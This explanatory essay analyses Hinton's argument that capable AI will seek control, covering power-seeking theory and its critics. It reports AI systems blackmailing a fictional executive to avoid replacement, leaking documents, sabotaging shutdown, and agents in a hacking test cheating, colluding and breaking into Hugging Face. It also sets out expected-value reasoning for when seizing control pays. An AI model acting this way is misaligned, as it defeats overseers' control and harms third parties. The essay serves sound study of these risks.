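# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that superintelligent AI will seek control through subgoals

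## How Hinton has stated the argument since 2023

Since May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that AI systems much more capable than people are likely to try to take control from humans, even if nobody builds the systems to want it. He reasons that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it can decide what happens and nobody can switch it off, and that a clever enough system will work this out. Hinton calls control a "subgoal", meaning a goal pursued because it helps achieve another. He has made the case in lectures, press interviews and a briefing for US senators. His main argument has hardly changed in three and a half years, but he has revised some of the supporting steps, and a few of those revisions change what a critic would have to refute.

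### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He spent decades working on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units, when most researchers thought little of them. He helped develop backpropagation, the procedure by which nearly all such networks now learn. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Google bought his three-person company in 2013, and he worked there until the start of May 2023, when he left aged 75. Two of his reasons were his age and a new view of how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He also wanted to discuss safety "without having to worry about how it interacts with Google's business" (Taylor 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare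 scenario’*), though he thought Google had behaved responsibly. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says he left to "blow the whistle".

Hinton came to think that digital systems may learn better than brains do, after long assuming the opposite. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model in spring 2023, seemed to him to hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person in about a hundredth of the connections. Identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn, so if 10,000 copies study different data, each ends up knowing what all of them found out. Conversations in early 2023 with Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at Toronto, and with others helped turn this conclusion into a reason to speak publicly. In *Geoffrey Hinton: It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, a New Yorker podcast episode, he calls himself "a kind of latecomer"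 to worrying about the risks.

### Agents and subgoals

The argument concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to reach a goal. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, such as the task a user has set. A subgoal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal.

Hinton's usual example is a trip to Europe. A traveller in North America who wants to get to Europe has to get to an airport first. The traveller may dislike airports, and nobody told them to go to one, but the subgoal follows from the destination and the need to cross an ocean. A traveller bound for Tokyo would have the same subgoal. Hinton thinks control is similarly useful for achieving nearly any goal. He uses "control" to mean the power to decide what happens, including whether anyone can stop the system.

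### The EmTech Digital talk of 3 May 2023

Hinton first stated the argument in full two days after his departure from Google became public, speaking by video link to EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* is an automatic, often garbled transcript of the whole exchange, and Brown printed a clean version of the key sentences.

In the passage, Hinton was answering an objection from Will Douglas Heaven, the editor interviewing him. Hinton had just said that smart machines would find their way around any rules people set. Heaven replied that a step still seemed to be missing, because the machines would need some motivation of their own.

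Hinton called this a very good point. He said evolution gave humans goals that they find very hard to turn off. They try to avoid damage to their bodies, which he said is what pain is about, to get enough to eat, and to make copies of themselves. He gave the Shakers as an example of a group that did turn one of these goals off. They did not believe in sex, and he said they are no longer around. AI systems have no such built-in goals, he said, because people made them and they did not evolve.

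Hinton granted that if people can put the goals into AI systems, maybe all will be well. His "big worry" was that sooner or later someone would "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals". He said a system with that ability would "very quickly realize" that control is a very good subgoal, because it helps achieve the others. If such systems "get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble", he said.

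The two records differ on whether the technology could already create subgoals. Brown reports Hinton saying that some versions, like ChatGPT, already can. In the Coconote transcript, he says more cautiously that they "almost have that already" and points to versions of ChatGPT that call ChatGPT. He probably meant the experimental programs of that spring that fed a chatbot's output back to it as its next instruction, so that it could split a task into parts and work through them. Either way, he was describing something that people add to a language model from outside.

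Elsewhere in the talk Hinton explained why a system that sought control would succeed. He asked the audience to imagine a two-year-old who makes rules for what a parent may do, but the parent could follow the rules and still go wherever they liked. He also said the system would not need a body, because it would have read Machiavelli and every novel and could persuade people to pull the levers for it.

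### The argument in six steps

Hinton does not number his steps, but the talk and his later statements fit the following order.

1. People give agents goals.
2. To reach those goals, agents form subgoals.
3. Control helps with almost any goal.
4. A sufficiently capable agent will see that control would help.
5. It will therefore seek control.
6. Being smarter than people, it will get control, partly by manipulating them.

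These claims differ in kind. Steps 1 and 2 describe how developers build agents, and anyone can check them by looking at the products. Step 3 is more about the world than about AI, since it would be true or false of human politicians and companies too. Step 4 is a forecast about ability.

The inference from step 4 to step 5 looks like the weakest in the argument. An agent can see that something would help without pursuing it, as a tenant may notice that theft would cover the rent and still not steal. An agent that sees the use of control will seek it only if nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain. Hinton in effect admits this when he says that things may turn out fine if people can put the right goals in. His argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody currently knows how to do that reliably.

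Step 6 is about who wins, and it could fail even if the first five steps hold, for instance if people keep some advantage that intelligence cannot overcome. None of the six steps involves anyone dying. Hinton also warns of extermination, but that requires the further premise that people would be in the way.

### From "Putin" to the US Senate

In the earliest version, a reckless dictator causes step 2. On 2 May 2023, the day before EmTech, the BBC asked Hinton to elaborate on his fear of powerful AI in the wrong hands. Taylor reports that he described "kind of a nightmare scenario" in which "some bad actor" like the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, decides to give robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and the robots eventually arrive at "I need to get more power". A listener could reasonably conclude that the remedy was to keep the technology away from dictators. At EmTech the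 next day, Hinton said "someone" instead of describing a dictator.

In Hinton's November 2023 version of the argument, any competent engineer would give an AI system the ability to create subgoals. He told Rothman (2023), in the New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that to make a system effective "you need to give it the ability to create its own subgoals". This is a much stronger version of step 2. If that ability is part of what makes an agent worth buying, companies will supply it without malice or carelessness, and a ban aimed at bad actors would not stop them. Putin still appears in the profile, but there he gives an autonomous weapon the goal of killing Ukrainians. That danger comes from the choice of goal, at step 1, and Hinton now kept it separate from the danger that a harmless goal leads to a bid for control.

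Rothman also put the argument to Yann LeCun, Hinton's former collaborator, who then ran AI research at Meta. LeCun answered that the desire to dominate "has nothing to do with intelligence" and comes from testosterone. This does not rebut Hinton, who had already conceded that AI lacks the drives evolution gave to animals. The agent in his argument wants control only as a means to its other goals. LeCun also said that it will be relatively easy to design AI systems whose objectives align with ours. This is a more serious objection, because if it is true, step 5 of Hinton's argument does not follow from step 4.

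In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Hinton presented the subgoal argument alongside a separate worry about AIs competing with one another. The next real change to his list of subgoals came in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that smart agents would quickly develop two subgoals, "stay alive" and "get more control", and proposed "maternal instincts" towards people as a remedy.

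Hinton's later naming of survival as a subgoal is compatible with what he said at EmTech, although there he had used keeping one's body from harm as a leading example of what evolution gave to humans and not to machines. An agent with no instinct for self-preservation can still reason that it will not finish its task if someone shuts it down, and protect itself for that reason. Survival was arguably part of the argument from the start, since Hinton's broad definition of control includes whether anyone can stop the system. But naming it separately made the argument easier to test, because an experimenter can threaten a model with replacement and watch what it does.

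In 2026 Hinton made his case on Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast StarTalk, at Ai4 again, and then to politicians. On 16 September he addressed a briefing for senators at the US Capitol led by Bernie Sanders, according to KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). Eight days later he gave a long interview to the Atlantic, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports the passages on subgoals. In this version of the argument, the agent derives its subgoals by itself from the goals people gave it, and some of them could make it "want to get rid of people" even with no bad actor involved. Hinton illustrated this with an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide. He also said that an AI would secure its own survival in order to carry out its mission. For the first time he cited incidents, including models that attempted blackmail in tests and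 the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

In the Atlantic interview, Hinton also extended the argument to AI with good intentions. He said a "very benevolent" superintelligence (an AI much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) would push people aside only when its mission required it. But if it were so much smarter than people, he said, much of the time "it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. On this view, kindness limits the damage but does not prevent step 5. He did not hold this view firmly. In the same interview he said that "maybe we're safer" with a more intelligent AI whose main concern is human well-being, and that the trouble with present systems is that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". The two remarks are consistent only if people could lose control to such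 an AI and still be fairly safe, which Hinton seems to accept.

His autumn statements added less to the structure of the argument. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This bears directly on the move from step 4 to step 5, since it denies that a system will come to share human aims just by becoming smarter. He added that training a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. A week later he told Channel 4 News that a superintelligence could easily get rid of people "if it saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). The argument needs this extra premise to reach extermination, and Hinton stated it only as a condition.

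### How sure, and how soon

Hinton's tone has hardened. In May 2023 he called a bid for power by AI a "worst-case scenario" and said it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. In 2026 he often says that AI "will" take control, and that there is "a significant chance" it exterminates mankind. Some of this change may come from reporters printing the sentences that sound most alarming, and some comes from the incidents of the past year. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) relays his remark to the Guardian in October 2026 that people used to dismiss rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all ...".

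Hinton's timescales have also become shorter, although the figures measure different things. As a younger researcher, he thought his work might take a century to produce results. In May 2023 he thought AI systems were "very close" to being more intelligent than people. He told Lazarus, who interviewed him for The Spectator, that it might take 20 years or five. In autumn 2026 he gave deadlines for people to act, saying that Congress may have one year left to impose safety measures and that humanity has "a couple of years to adapt". He also believes that AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help. The forecast of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, which made headlines after the Hinton Lectures, came from the other speaker, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and Field attributes no such date to Hinton.

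His advice has also shifted. At EmTech he called it "silly to sign petitions saying please stop now", because he thought competition between companies and between countries made a halt impossible. In October 2026 he was one of about 400 scientists who signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Kennedy places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, but Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

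Hinton has not changed step 3 of the argument. He called "get more control" a general-purpose subgoal in 2023 and still does. He also still uses the comparison with children, though the two-year-old of his EmTech talk became, at the Hinton Lectures, a five-year-old who has to supervise "an extremely tough adult". He has never claimed to have a solution. In 2023 he told Rothman that "nobody knows the answer" to how one keeps AI from ever wanting control, and three years later he was still saying that people do not know how to keep a superintelligence in check.

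### The 10–20% estimate and Jensen Huang

Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but reports differ on what the catastrophe is. Constantin describes it as AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades, while Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as societal collapse, a much milder outcome.

In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that estimates like his 10–20% amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to compute a precise probability. He told Lazarus that someone who faces two possible outcomes and has very little understanding of what is going on should say 50%. His own estimate is lower than that, so by this standard it already includes some optimism.

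Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate in September 2026 on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. He said the figure was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He added that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He also said that talk of doom does harm, for example by scaring young people away from college, though such harm would not make the estimate less accurate.

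Hinton replied through the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you were told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

Huang is right that no body of data yields 10% or 20%, and Hinton had conceded this a month before the podcast came out. The bus reply doesn't need a precise number. Most people would refuse the bus at 1% too, so the guess could be ten times too high and the advice would still hold. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Buses have crash records, so someone who quotes 10% for a bus presumably has evidence. Skipping one bus is also a minor inconvenience, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean giving up the medical advances Hinton expects from it.

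The reply cannot show that the risk is nearer to 10% than to one in a million, a risk people accept every day when they board buses. Support for the higher figure has to come from the six steps, and nothing that Scribner quotes from Huang addresses them.

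## Why control would serve almost any goal, and the carbon dioxide example

In his Atlantic interview of September 2026, Hinton imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. In Ma's account of the example, a "really smart" one would work out that people asked for less carbon dioxide in order "to have a better world to live in", so they probably didn't intend the AI to get rid of them. But Hinton also thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control to get things done.

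Greater intelligence would reduce one danger in the carbon dioxide example and increase another. An agent that removes people to cut emissions has misread its goal, and Hinton expects smarter agents not to make that mistake. But an agent may understand the goal perfectly and still take control, because it knows that people want a liveable planet but take decades to agree on a carbon tax, vote out the governments that pass one, and could switch the agent off before it finishes. A smarter agent would see these obstacles more clearly and overcome them more easily.

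Misreading the request seems the lesser worry, since getting rid of eight billion people takes far more ability than understanding why someone might want less carbon dioxide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a similar example, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) put that plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model, and it refused, giving the obvious moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do, but GPT-4o at least understood the request as Hinton's "really smart" AI would. Hinton and Thorstad disagree about whether an agent that understands people will still try to take control from them.

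### Instrumental convergence

Long before Hinton made his argument, philosophers called the idea in steps 3 to 5 "instrumental convergence". This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some subgoals, such as survival, resources and power.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), reasoning from microeconomics rather than from guesses about machine psychology. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), nobody has to program these drives in, because for almost any objective, a system makes no further progress once it is destroyed or disabled. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency, not a feeling, but some readers objected that the word implied desire. According to *Instrumental succession*, this is partly why the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke of "instrumental values".

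In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom proposed that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Without that thesis, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to want only good things.

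Hinton shares the core of this reasoning, including the claim that control-seeking needs no evolved instinct, but his list of subgoals is shorter. He usually names survival and control, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom also discuss self-improvement, resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many of these are ways of gaining or keeping power, so Hinton's "control" arguably covers most of the list. Hinton also leaves out Bostrom's qualifications. Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals, which is a weaker claim than Hinton's recent statements that AI will take control.

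Thorstad objects that Bostrom's sentence moves too quickly from power being useful (step 3) to agents pursuing it (step 5). Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he values fairness, the law and other people's welfare as well as money. Hinton's conclusion requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. An agent could want some power without wanting that much, as most people who want a pay rise do.

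### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of the thesis on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which reached its final form in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function assigns those rewards, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They defined the power of a state s as:

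POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the best possible plan would collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

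Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions, counted among the versions of a reward function made by reshuffling which state gets which reward. Under some conditions, the best plan for most reward functions also leads towards the state with more options. Shutdown is a state with no exit, so under those conditions the best plan for most reward functions avoids it.

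A small example shows where such results come from. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, that staying on lets the agent choose among three others, and that the agent's values for all four are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on offers n outcomes, the probability that it is best is n/(n + 1), which is 9/10 for nine outcomes and 99/100 for ninety-nine. The agent stays on because its favourite outcome is probably one that shutdown would rule out, not because it fears death or values power for its own sake.

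The weak point is the random draw, since developers do not choose an agent's goals at random. Turner and colleagues' theorem also covers only optimal policies, meaning the best possible plan for a given reward function. They left it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn, and they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. A trained language model is not an optimal policy for a random reward function, so the theorem does not directly predict what one will do. In step 4, Hinton in effect assumes that as agents get smarter, they will come to resemble the ideal planner closely enough for the theorem's conclusion to apply.

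Thorstad, whose paper had an earlier version called *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also argues that reshuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent. An agent that most prefers being off will shut itself down, no matter how many versions of it with reshuffled values would stay on. His other objection is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is far from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense.

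Thorstad's most inventive objection, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. Dreamland then has the most options, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents should want to go there. In the small illustration, if shutdown led to ten dream outcomes, with values drawn in the same way, staying on would be best with probability only 3/13. One can reply that a sensible agent would see that all ten dreams are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes.

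### How far the thesis survives

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices instrumental rationality would favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that allow more choices later. These biases can conflict when an agent seeks power, because power opens up more plans but those plans may be less predictable. Gallow said that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given decision. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that getting rid of people could even reduce an agent's options, because fewer agents would be left to interact with.

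In reply, Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Roughly speaking, a living agent can, by doing nothing, get the one lottery left to a dead agent, and it can get others too. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival. Some resources, such as money or computing power, may improve an agent's prospects whichever outcomes it prefers. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals will then choose the better position with probability 1 and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

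Gallow had warned that if "power" just means the ability to get what one wants, it is trivial that power is useful. Tarsney's result is less trivial because it implies that agents would take risks, and so give something up, for power.

Tarsney finds a limit, however, because most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally will prefer the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest will prefer the second. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

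The limit matters less when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks most agents that maximise expected value would be inclined to seek such power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides. In a world with many rivals, where no agent has a realistic chance of that much power, he thinks the thesis may be of fairly little use for predicting how agents will behave.

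### When a bid for control pays

A second example shows how much those exceptions matter. Suppose that an agent working under human control completes its task with probability 0.9. It could instead try to take control. If the attempt works, the agent is certain to complete the task, and if the attempt fails, the task fails too. If completing the task counts as 1 and failing counts as 0, obeying has an expected value of 0.9. An attempt that works with probability p has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so trying to take control is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.9.

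Superintelligence matters to the argument because it raises p. An agent about as capable as a person would have to beat governments, armies and other AIs to gain control, and its chance of doing so would be far below 0.9. It would do better to cooperate, even if control would be useful to it. If the same agent had the same goal but far more ability, seeking control could become the better choice, so good behaviour by weak agents is poor evidence that strong ones will behave well.

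The numbers are also somewhat reassuring, because even a bid that is certain to work raises the chance of success only from 0.9 to 1. If the agent's aversion to taking control from people outweighs a tenth of the value of its task, it will never make the bid. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* makes a related point about survival, which can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. If an agent wants to finish a report and also to obey orders to stop, staying on helps with the first goal but conflicts with the second once it is told to stop.

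This reassurance no longer holds if people would obstruct the task. Suppose the carbon dioxide agent expects only a 0.2 chance of success under human control. An attempt to take control with a 0.3 chance of working is then worthwhile, and a loss of 0.1 from trying no longer rules out an attempt that is likely to work. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for ambitious tasks that people would slow down or stop, and weak for an agent that books flights.

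### LeCun's objection

LeCun thinks an AI system's drives and guardrails are a design choice, so engineers can give it objectives that include obedience and concern for people. That may sound easy if a penalty of a tenth can be enough.

Developers mostly train goals into AI systems instead of writing them down, and training can produce goals nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head.

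Thorstad thinks these cases show little about advanced AI, because they involve very simple systems, and broader training should make such errors rarer and smaller. He is probably right about the bucket case. But an agent could understand a rule without giving it enough weight, and developers would need to be confident that it gives the rule enough weight before it had a good chance of winning control. Tarsney says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard, but that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. LeCun has identified a condition that would make the argument fail, but he has not shown that engineers can reliably meet it.

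### Competition among AIs

Hinton also worries that competition could produce AIs that seek control, even if none of them works out that control is a useful subgoal. If there are several superintelligences, they may compete for resources such as the computing hardware they run on. Those that grab more will get smarter or make more copies of themselves, and in time they will predominate.

This partly answers LeCun, since selection can favour drives that no engineer designed. It also weakens Hinton's concession at EmTech that AI systems did not evolve, because they could start to evolve under enough competition.

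Selection of this kind needs systems that vary, pass on their traits and multiply according to how many resources they acquire. At present companies decide which models to copy and how much hardware each gets, which is more like dog breeding than natural selection and could favour obedience. The competition argument becomes strong only once AIs obtain hardware for themselves or companies reward them for acquiring it. It also suits a different world from the subgoal argument, because competition would be fierce among many evenly matched AIs, each with little hope of the near-absolute power that Tarsney thinks most tempting.

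### "Maternal instincts"

In One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, Hinton says the only hope is working out how to make a benevolent superintelligence that "doesn't want to get rid of people". The maternal instincts he proposed at Ai4 are meant to make it benevolent. A baby has a good deal of control over its far more capable mother because evolution made mothers care about their babies.

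A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself and remove its instinct to care about people. Hinton answers that an AI that cared about people would not want to stop caring, just as a mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child because she can see what would happen to the child.

This answer relies on instrumental convergence. Omohundro and Bostrom included keeping one's goals among the subgoals they described, and Gallow, who is sceptical about much of the rest, also found a bias towards it. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals.

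A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Southan and colleagues' *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, then leaves the wall half finished on the second. On Southan and colleagues' view, she has made no mistake about means on either day, because she was painting on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

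The critic replies that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and had to keep that goal to get one. This seems right for any agent that judges the future by what it wants now. Another participant contrasts such an agent with one that judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. That second kind of agent would have a reason to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Hinton's caring AI has to judge by its present goals, because only then does people's future suffering count against the pill.

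Southan accepts in the same discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. The paper argues only that giving them up need not be instrumentally irrational. On this view, Hinton's remedy could still work but is not guaranteed to, because developers would have to train the AI both to care about people and to judge changes to itself by that care.

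If they succeeded, the same stability that kept a good AI from being corrupted would also make an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people resist correction. Maternal care can also involve a lot of control. Mothers decide when small children go to bed and whether they may cross the road, so an AI that loved people could still make their decisions for them, as Hinton expects of a benevolent AI with a mission to complete.

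## What blackmail tests and the Hugging Face break-in show about AI subgoals

Hinton now supports his argument with things AI systems have done. The two cases he cites most often are tests in which models tried blackmail to avoid replacement and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both are good evidence for step 2, that agents form subgoals nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence for step 5, that agents seek control.

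### The blackmail experiment

Hinton named survival as a subgoal at Ai4 in August 2025. In *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan set his remark beside the case of a model that had tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair. This happened in a test, and the engineer, like everyone else in these tests, was fictional. The fullest account of the tests is *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

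Each model played Alex, an agent that handled a company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had the opposite aims. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the experimenters had ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied, for instance, that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached.

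Anthropic ran this version 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. It then removed the goal conflict by giving the model no goal and stating that its replacement had the same priorities. In a separate scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. There, Anthropic kept the goal conflict but guaranteed that nobody would replace the model. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

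| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once.

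GPT-4.1's behavior largely fits Hinton's argument, since the model seemed to treat survival as a means to its goal. It used blackmail when replacement would have defeated its goal, but not when it had no goal to protect. It also leaked documents to serve the goal when its own survival was not at stake.

Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain as the pursuit of a subgoal, because it still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs when its replacement would have pursued the same priorities and done the job better. An agent that valued survival only as a means should have welcomed that replacement. In some transcripts, the models doubted the assurance about the replacement, or reasoned that their shutdown must be bad because they had served the company well. In others, they went straight to statements like "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects a mixture of faulty reasoning, suspicion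 and some inherent desire for self-preservation. Such a desire would be closer to the evolved drives that Hinton says machines lack than to a subgoal.

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking scenario. All eight led to some leaks, which fits Hinton's claim that the particular goal hardly matters. But the leak rate ranged from 84% for a goal of protecting individual autonomy to 2% for a goal of putting ethical principles first. This gives some support to LeCun's view that the right objectives can keep an AI in check, although 2% would be a lot for an agent that faced such choices every day.

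### Stories, tests and ambiguous orders

The blackmail test's secret affair, new boss and 5 p.m. deadline resemble the plot of a thriller. Human writing contains many stories in which a machine fights back against people who want to switch it off, so a model trained on that writing may be continuing the story. A model that did this with a real email account would still be dangerous, but the danger would come from what it had read rather than from working out that survival is useful. Developers might reduce that danger by changing the training text.

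Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model called the scenario a test 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real. Anthropic concludes that its experiments may underestimate how badly models would behave in less artificial settings.

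The same figures also show that the behaviour is fragile. Blackmail in the two groups combined makes up about 16% of all runs. Even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the total would be below 30%, compared with at least 86% without the extra question. The figures also don't rule out imitation, because a model acting out a story may call the events real as part of the story.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticised research on AI "scheming" more broadly. It compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's experiment, which had control conditions and counted outcomes over many runs. The choice of scenario is a greater weakness. The experimenters had repeatedly revised their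 prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more, so the 96% blackmail rate reflects how well those revisions worked and is not an estimate of how likely an office assistant is to turn to blackmail.

Anthropic defends the tests by saying that it was looking for failures before they happened in the real world, and that prompts it had tuned on Claude also worked on most other companies' models. When it added an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Unclear rules may therefore explain some of the original behaviour, but the model still often resorted to blackmail when it had a clear rule.

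A similar dispute followed shutdown tests that the nonprofit Palisade Research ran in 2025. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that o3 had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade replied with further tests in which some other models, including Grok 4, still interfered with the shutdown under clearer instructions.

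Ambiguity therefore explains o3's behaviour well, but not every model's. Part of Hinton's worry also remains. An agent that disables a shutdown because it prioritises finishing its task has made survival a subgoal, even if one clear sentence is enough to stop it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in had real victims, and nobody designed it to tempt the agents into misbehaving. OpenAI had given them a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

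Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal system. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

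The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the company found that the agents had reached five customer datasets that appeared related to the test, as well as internal credentials, a database and some source code repositories. It found no unauthorised change in any software it released. OpenAI later said that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

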